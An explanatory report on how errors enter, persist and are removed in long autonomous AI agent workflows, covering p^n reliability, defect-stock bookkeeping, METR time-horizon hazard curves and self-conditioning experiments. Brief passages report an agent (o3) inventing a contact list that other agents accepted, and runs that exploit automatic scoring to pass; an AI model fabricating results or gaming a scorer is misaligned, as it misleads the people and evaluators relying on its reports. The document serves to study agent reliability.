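# How undetected errors accumulate in long autonomous AI workflows

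## How errors enter, stay hidden and are removed

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and chooses its next action, with little or no human input. Companies and researchers now give agents jobs that take hundreds or thousands of steps. Some steps go wrong without anyone noticing, and the agent builds later work on the wrong results. The number of errors in the finished work depends on how often errors enter, how long they stay unnoticed and how many are removed by checking. Engineers studied these quantities in software and hardware long before language models existed, and much of the theory comes from their work.

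### A misread hotel price

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed agent runs, describes one run in detail. A user wanted a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. One agent looked for lodging, others handled transport and food, a verifier checked the results, and a manager put the plan together. The run took 223 steps, each a recorded event in the log.

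At step 72 a search returned prices for several properties. The lodging agent wrote five of them into the team's shared notes at steps 73 to 77, each time recording the price of one night as the total for two. One of the five was a one-bedroom apartment at $317, which the agent recommended at step 83. At step 86 the planner allocated the $172 that seemed to be left over to food and activities. The verifier approved the budget, and when it rechecked the lodging after a change in the transport plans, it again took the nightly price as the total. Near the end the manager corrected a different mistake, a food and activities allowance of $357 that should have been $257, but left the $317 unchanged. The final plan put the traveller in the apartment for both nights, which costs $634 at the nightly rate. The flights cost another $596, so the trip came to $1,230 before any meals.

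The agents' error was partly excusable because the search result did not indicate whether its prices were per night. The per-night rule comes from TravelPlanner, the benchmark that set the task. The benchmark's grader failed the run for other reasons and never ran its budget test, so only the later diagnosis revealed the overspend.

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. An *error* is a wrong step, here the misreading that began at step 73. A *defect* is the lasting fault that an error leaves in the work, here the $317 in the notes and in every budget that used it. A defect is *hidden* until a person or program notices it, and its *latency* is the number of steps or the time between its entry and its discovery. Nobody discovered this one during the run, so its latency was longer than the roughly 150 steps that remained. The *catch rate* of a check is the share of existing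 defects that it flags. The budget contained at least two defects when the manager last checked it, and the manager flagged one. *Residual defects* are those left in the work after all checks and repairs.

Reliability engineers use some of these words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a fault as the cause, an error as the bad internal state that results, and a failure as what reaches the user. Its "error" is therefore closer to what this report calls a defect.

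After the decisive error, the median failed run in the collection continued for another 48 steps, and 28.4% of failed runs continued for more than 100. Zhang and colleagues point out that these figures count every later step, whether or not it was related to the error, so they are not latencies. The collection contains only failures, so it leaves out early errors that an agent corrected in time.

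### The chance of a flawless run

The usual way to reason about long runs starts from *per-step accuracy*, the probability p that a step is right given that everything before it was right. The first step is right with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and all n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

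n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99, the chance of no error falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, this takes about 693 steps, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can run for ten times as many steps at the same odds. A 99% chance of no error allows only 10 steps, even at p = 0.999. A run as long as the trip plan would have an 80% chance of no error at p = 0.999 and an 11% chance at p = 0.99.

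The *hazard*, 1 − p, is the probability of failing at the next step (or in the next minute) given no failure so far. The formula pⁿ applies when the hazard is the same at every step.

Its best-known use concerns text rather than agents. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. By July 2023, LeCun (2023), a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, was arguing that this dooms such models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) drew all possible texts as a branching tree in which the correct answers occupy a small part. Every token has some probability e of leading out of that part, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On the slide, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

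LeCun acknowledges in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption", and LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes that the argument assumes that the error rate is constant across positions, that errors are independent of one another, and that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these assumptions, especially those with a strict checker that lets the model back up and try again.

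*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that every token has the same error rate. It argues that the reliability of a long text depends on a few decision points, and that the other tokens hardly matter. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 such points and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the whole text comes out right 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that 1% error rate, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. How much this helps long outputs depends on whether the number of decision points levels off as the text grows, which will differ from task to task.

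*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step is one round of thought, action and result, and every step in the software and computer-use runs is labeled correct or incorrect. Errors in these labeled runs were not independent. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may reflect hard stretches of a task, where any step is likely to go wrong, rather than one error causing the next.

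The formula pⁿ still holds when errors cluster in this way, as long as p is the accuracy of a step *given that every earlier step was right*. Estimating p by counting wrong steps across whole runs makes the chance of a flawless run look too low when errors cluster like this. If we model the software runs as a simple chain with the two probabilities above, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. Using that average as the error rate gives a run of 28 steps, the mean length in the software set, a 25% chance of being flawless. Using the 3.0% error rate that applies while the run is still free of errors gives 43%.

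The **no-recovery assumption** is that a workflow never corrects an error, so its chance of success equals its chance of making no errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for text that the model cannot revise, but it fits agents badly because they can reopen a file, run the tests and change what they wrote.

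Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs still solved the task after a first mistake. The rate depended heavily on the environment the agent worked in. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because they learned of the problem from a failing test or an error message. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, without a single decisive mistake.

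### What the formula leaves out

Even if p is correct and the hazard is constant, pⁿ is only the chance that a run has no errors. It doesn't distinguish a run with one error from a run with fifty. At p = 0.99, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 0.00004 chance of being flawless, which is a good reason to expect errors but doesn't help in deciding what to do about them. The expected number of errors is 10. Whether 10 errors are disastrous or easily corrected depends on what they are and whether anyone has found them.

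Some errors take far more work to find than to fix. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. Claude had copied the formula at the start of the draft paper from a different physical system without adapting it, so the formula was wrong, and all the later results followed from it. Claude could not find the mistake by itself. Schwartz did not see it right away either, and then needed hours to confirm it. Fixing it took a single instruction, after which Claude derived the missing piece and recalculated.

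An error can also waste hours of work even if it doesn't appear in the final product. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a project in which several agents worked together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. If one of them had tried to open the list in the first minute, the group would have lost almost no time.

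The end of a run does not show whether it contains defects. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct by itself. The agent had resumed taking sensible steps, but they built on a defect that was still there. A measure based only on whether each step is correct therefore cannot distinguish repairing a defect from resuming correct steps without repairing it.

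### Counting the defects that remain

A simple piece of bookkeeping captures more of this. Suppose that at each step a new defect enters with probability e, and that each hidden defect has a probability d of being found and repaired. Write H(t) for the expected number of hidden defects after t steps. A share d of the old ones disappears at the next step and e new ones arrive on average:

H(t + 1) = (1 − d) × H(t) + e

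The number stops changing when arrivals balance removals, that is when d × H = e. The stock of hidden defects then sits at

H = e / d

A defect with a chance d of discovery at every step stays hidden for 1/d steps on average, so the average stock of hidden defects, e/d, is the entry rate multiplied by the mean latency. This relation is called Little's law in queueing theory. For example, the average number of people in a shop equals their arrival rate times the average time they stay. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and stays. If half the defects are discovered after one step and the other half after 99, the mean latency is 50 steps, and the average stock is the same as when every defect has a 2% chance of discovery at each step.

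With e = 0.01 and d = 0.02, the stock of hidden defects settles at 0.5 and gets within 5% of that level in about 150 steps. Without detection, it keeps growing and reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. The table adds two more agents, one whose defects are much harder to find and one that makes a tenth as many errors but never finds any.

| Entry rate e | Discovery rate d | Hidden defects after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Settles at |
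|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | never |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | never |

The agents in the top three rows have the same per-step accuracy, 99%, and so the same pⁿ at every length. After 1,000 steps their stocks of hidden defects differ by a factor of up to twenty. After 100 steps they differ by little more than a factor of two, so a short test could easily miss the difference. The agent in the bottom row has a tenth of the top-row agent's error rate and carries fewer hidden defects at first. From about step 500 onwards it carries more, because nothing removes them.

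The old formula is the special case d = 0, in which no errors are detected. The chance that no hidden defect is present after 1,000 steps is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, as before. With d = 0.02, it is about 61%. Some error has almost certainly occurred in both runs, but with detection the work is more likely than not to be free of hidden defects at any given moment.

The discovery rate d depends on how often an agent checks its work, how likely each check is to catch a defect, and whether the agent then repairs the defect correctly. If an agent checks at random moments, on average once every 25 steps, and each check has a catch rate of 50%, then d is 0.02, assuming the agent correctly repairs every defect it finds. That assumption can fail badly, as it did for the computer-use agents that noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck. Such defects are no longer hidden, but they are still residual.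 The model also leaves out checks at fixed intervals, defects that no check can catch, and defects that cause further defects. Any of these can change the level of the stock or keep it from settling.

Measuring e and d is difficult. Once the number of hidden defects has settled, defects are discovered at the same rate as they enter, whatever the value of d. In the long run, the agents in the top two rows would both show one discovery per 100 steps, although one carries twenty times as many hidden defects as the other, so counting the bugs found per week would not distinguish them. Someone would have to trace each discovered defect back to the step where it entered, which is difficult even with the full log. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators read the same failed run, they named the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and the best automatic method matched the final human answer in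 24.1%. Rahman and colleagues gave a similar task to six large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which have since had successors. None located the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs, though a much smaller model trained for the task did better.

Latencies measured this way are also too short, because the average excludes defects that nobody has found yet. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago and built statistical models, called software reliability growth models, that use the times at which earlier faults were found to estimate how many remain.

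## Task-length tests: does the failure rate stay constant?

The formula pⁿ assumes that an agent with no mistakes so far is as likely to fail at its thousandth step as at its first. The best-known data on this come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents on software tasks of very different lengths. If the failure rate per step is constant, we can estimate an agent's reliability on short tasks from its success rate on long ones. If the rate varies, that estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

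### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times the people and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no usable time. Each agent attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt pass or fail. METR then fits a falling curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is where the curve crosses 80%.

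A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A hazard estimated from these data is a chance of failure per hour of human work. Converting it into per-step accuracy requires knowing how many steps the agent takes to do that work.

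Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the 50% horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

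METR's newest results, from November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from coverage in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

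The reanalyses of the failure rate use the older tasks, few of which are long. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning research tasks.

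The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of that analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the individual horizons.

### Three curves

Write S(t) for the chance that an agent succeeds at a task of length t, and h for its 50% horizon. Analysts have fitted three main curves to METR's data:

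Constant hazard: S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Weibull: S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Log-logistic: S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant-hazard curve is pⁿ with n counting minutes of human work instead of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed it as the simplest explanation of METR's results. If a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one fails the whole, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The curve implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He described the evidence as suggestive and asked for a formal comparison with other curves.

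Gus Hamilton made such a comparison in January 2026, using the Weibull curve. This is a standard tool of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard is constant when the curve's shape parameter k is 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by a factor of about 2.5 each time the task length grows tenfold.

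Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the human testers. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but k hardly changed from one generation to the next. Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that a better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

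METR uses the log-logistic curve, in which β sets how steeply success falls with task length. When β is 1 or less, its hazard also falls throughout. The two horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a β of almost exactly 1. The choice between the Weibull and the log-logistic therefore has little effect on whether the measured hazard falls, but it does change the estimate of how often an agent fails at short tasks.

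The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, though Hamilton found the log-logistic very slightly better. METR compared them by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did similarly well, and a log-logistic with the same β for every model predicted best. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the horizons at 99% reliability as deeply uncertain.

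### What a ten-hour horizon implies for short tasks

If an agent has a 50% horizon h of ten hours and a constant hazard, its 99% horizon t satisfies 2^(−t/h) = 0.99. This gives t = h × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5), or 600 minutes × 0.0145, which is just under 9 minutes. Under a Weibull curve, the factor 0.0145 is raised to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6, the factor becomes 0.00086 and the 99% horizon is about half a minute. The log-logistic curve in the table uses β = 0.73 so that it nearly matches the Weibull curve at 80%.

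| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3.2 hours | 10 hours | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.5 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.5 hours | 10 hours | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 1.1 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 10 hours | 27% |

If the hazard falls during a task, the success rate is higher on very long tasks and lower on short ones than under a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon. The Weibull and log-logistic curves almost coincide from 50% to 80% success, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. A steeper log-logistic would widen the gap, and in the fits that Ord discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

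METR does not publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if the scorers for two short tasks in a hundred rejected correct work, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

Failures on easy tasks already distort the published figures. As an experiment, METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on the easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

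The choice of curve matters most when an agent does many short jobs in a row. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because it requires a long task to be a coherent piece of work. Suppose the ten-hour agent does a hundred separate jobs that would each take a person six minutes. Under a constant hazard, the chance that all hundred succeed is 50%, the same as for one ten-hour task, and an average of 0.7 jobs fail. Under the Weibull with k = 0.6, each job has a 4.3% chance of failing. If the jobs are independent, an average of 4.3 fail and the chance that all hundred succeed is about 1%.

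### Does an agent get safer as a run goes on?

Hamilton found the falling hazard reassuring because agents did not seem to accumulate errors and get worse, and those that survived the early part of a task became less likely to fail. If that is right, long runs need the closest supervision near the start.

METR's curves use only the length of each task and whether the attempt passed, so they do not track what happens inside a run. The hazard in the second hour comes from comparing success on one-hour tasks with success on different tasks that take two hours. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if some tasks are harder than others per minute of work, the average hazard will fall with task length even if the hazard within every task is constant.

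For example, suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The agent never becomes more or less reliable as it works.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| 5 hours | 95% | 33% | 64% | 5.9% |
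| 10 hours | 90% | 11% | 51% | 3.0% |
| 20 hours | 82% | 1% | 41% | 1.3% |

The apparent hazard falls by a factor of eight because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at 1 and 20 hours has k = 0.69, well within the range Hamilton found for real models. Even if the chance of failure per hour doubled over 20 hours in both groups, the apparent hazard would still drop from 10.5% to about 2%.

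METR's results are good evidence that its tasks are mixed in this way. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes passed the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's horizon as METR then measured it. If length alone determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would have passed nearly all of them on some attempts and failed them on others.

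Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. They looked at each set of repeated attempts by one model at one task. If success depended only on the task's length and the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. The difference is partly because some tasks are hard for every model, and partly because particular models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks.

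Nguyen and Fithian also found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 10 minutes would pass 87% of the 2-minute tasks and 13% of the 30-minute ones. The longer tasks in this range must be much easier per minute of work, so the mixture changes with length.

Errors in the task lengths push k down further. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks recorded as one hour long really take four, and vice versa, which makes success appear to fall more slowly with length than it does. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6, the Weibull horizons before and after the correction imply that k rises from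 about 0.5 to about 0.66. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain, but the result suggests that noise explains some of the gap between k and 1, and that other causes, such as the mixture, explain the rest.

The lower k for humans is also hard to interpret. It could mean that people recover better from mistakes, and Ord still sees an important gap between people and agents. But the human curve pools people of different ability, which flattens it just as pooling easy and hard tasks does. People could also fail by giving up or running out of time after eight hours, whereas the models failed only by submitting wrong answers, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

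A falling hazard describes METR's success rates accurately, and it's a good reason not to use pⁿ to extrapolate from long tasks to short ones. But it's weak evidence that an agent is less likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same runs step by step, or change the history an agent sees while keeping the next step equally hard.

### Defects that pass the tests

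A pass means that the automatic scorer accepted the final result. An agent can pass because it made no errors, because it repaired every error it made, or because the scorer doesn't test for the defects that remain. METR's hazard therefore depends on how often the agent makes errors, how often it repairs them, and how many of the remaining defects the scorer can detect.

Missed defects can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a true half-life of 7.1 hours, but the scorer accepts one in five wrong results. Its measured 50% horizon will be ten hours. On 40-hour tasks it will seem to succeed 22% of the time, close to the Weibull figure in the first table, although only 2% of its results are correct. The accepted wrong results affect the measured success rate as a group of tasks that the agent can never fail would.

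METR checks for one kind of false pass, where a run exploits the scoring. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cases, and several people review them before it finalises the scores. These checks do not cover unintentional mistakes that the scorer was not built to detect. In follow-up work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm. Its November update includes work that no automatic test can score, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

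## A controlled execution test: do errors cause more errors?

METR's data cannot show whether an agent becomes less reliable during a run, because they compare different tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same and changed the history in the model's context. The task is tedious rather than difficult: the prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and the model keeps a running total as the user sends words. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57. Because the dictionary and the user's words give the model all the knowledge and planning it needs, it can fail only at execution.

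In each *step*, the model looks up one word's number and adds it to the total. In each *turn*, the user sends one or more words and the model replies with the new total. The researchers lengthened the task by adding turns or by sending more words per turn.

A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose a model writes 58 instead of 57, and the next word is worth 25. A reply of 83 counts as correct, although the true total is 82. The score therefore counts only new errors.

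### Near-perfect steps and short runs

The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to make an error in half of its runs.

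The first turn is easier than later ones because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number. But the models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They had trouble when they had to do both and keep track of a total.

Larger models lasted for more turns. In a separate test of models that reason before answering, Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is the same at every step, the length formula implies a per-step accuracy of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A short benchmark would probably miss that gap of 0.04 percentage points, but it made a fivefold difference in length. Newer versions of all three models have since been released.

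### Planting errors in the history

In the runs with one word per turn, accuracy on individual turns fell over time. The growing context or the model's own earlier errors could have caused the drop. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

If every earlier reply is correct, earlier errors cannot explain a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100, so the drop points to the length of the context. If the researchers then make more of the earlier replies wrong, the history stays about the same length, so any further drop must come from the errors.

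Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call the second effect **self-conditioning**, meaning that a model makes more new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. They suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

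Larger size helped models stay accurate over long tasks, but it did not stop earlier errors from causing more. Very large models that answer without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they got worse as the number of planted errors increased.

Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference. With Qwen3's thinking mode switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing a pattern of errors. Or they may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

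However, deleting old reasoning is not a safe general remedy. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The model produced a code in 34 runs, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs, including some aborted development runs, produced no code. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate fell sharply.

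### Inherited errors look similar

An agent can also stay wrong without making new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger task that required numbering each record. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own replies, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the uncorrected runs contain no new errors, because the model kept adding one correctly.

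Inherited errors can outnumber new ones. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes a 64-step run in which 19 steps were wrong because the model used a wrong or missing value directly, and 26 more were wrong because they built on those steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 on long data-analysis sessions. Among the failures specific to long sessions, the most common were turns that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from earlier.

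This makes many falling accuracy curves hard to interpret. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on 100-turn tasks, such as tracking a budget, with questions that stayed equally difficult throughout. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But the summary shortened the context, removed the model's old replies and corrected any inherited errors all at once, so the result doesn't show which of the three problems caused the decline.

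Later steps can also be harder. Serval's model had to recognise records it had seen before, and its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The extra errors came from records 150 or 300 steps old, which could appear only late in the run, and from new records the model wrongly reported as repeats. The model did not get worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

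Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and some older ones. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. In a smaller sample, the gain was about 7 points, whether or not the researchers repeated the placeholder to match the length of the original replies. These similar gains support the finding that the content of a history matters apart from its length. They don't measure self-conditioning alone, because the placeholders removed good replies along with bad ones. None of these later studies planted errors in the history of a 2026 reasoning model, so the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning still rests on results from Qwen3.

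### Does a shorter context help?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tasks involved following a sequence of instructions, such as updating several account balances. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain by calling a tool to discover each link. Seven of the nine models completed every two-link chain, but none completed more than a third of the 16-link chains.

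For the three instruction tasks, Mittal compared a full history with a shortened one that kept only recent turns and a carried-over state. Each doubling of the task's length reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

Sinha and colleagues found the opposite, that Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when they kept only the most recent turns. The tasks probably explain the difference. The latest running total contains everything needed to calculate the next one, so dropping older turns removes old errors without removing anything the model needs. A model that tracks several balances may lose information it needs. Mittal's result is a good reason not to cut an agent's history carelessly, but it doesn't show that a long context is harmless,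 because shortening the context also removed useful information.

Another of Mittal's comparisons fits less well with self-conditioning. When all the instructions arrived in one message, the model had no earlier replies to imitate, yet success declined about as steeply as with the full history. However, the model may still have conditioned on intermediate results within its single answer.

Mittal also found that per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first study found a change in the same direction, but inherited errors could account for much of the drop here, since Mittal describes errors as persisting once they occur. However, pⁿ fitted the success rates better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Both findings can hold if accuracy falls mainly after the first error, because by then the run has already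 failed. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are less useful, because they give a 42% success rate over eight steps from an average accuracy of 61% per step, while 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

### Evidence from real tools

Experiments with running totals don't show how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. These are rough estimates based on short descriptions of what went wrong.

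In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used a larger record, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times with real software tools. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used and labeled any other tool "off-canonical". When the same model both passed and failed the same task, its successful runs stayed closer to that list. One off-canonical call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-canonical by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

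In their review *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat this result, alongside the planted-error experiment, as support for a causal claim. The result seems too weak for that. Lee compares calls within the same run, which rules out differences between models and tasks, but Lee didn't assign the off-path calls at random. An unusual tool may need several calls in a row, and an unusual route isn't necessarily wrong. As a better test, Lee proposes copying a run at the point where it drifts, steering one copy back towards the usual path and comparing the outcomes. Rahman and colleagues' finding that errors cluster in software and computer-use runs is also observational.

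Success rates at different task lengths are weaker evidence still. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and found that average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. They argue that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, and that linked errors are the likely reason. For example, Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones, so a constant error rate would predict 33% success on the long tasks, but the model passed only 22.2%. However, the same rule predicts too low a success rate for eight of the ten models. Overall, these results look more like the falling hazard in METR's data than like errors causing more errors.

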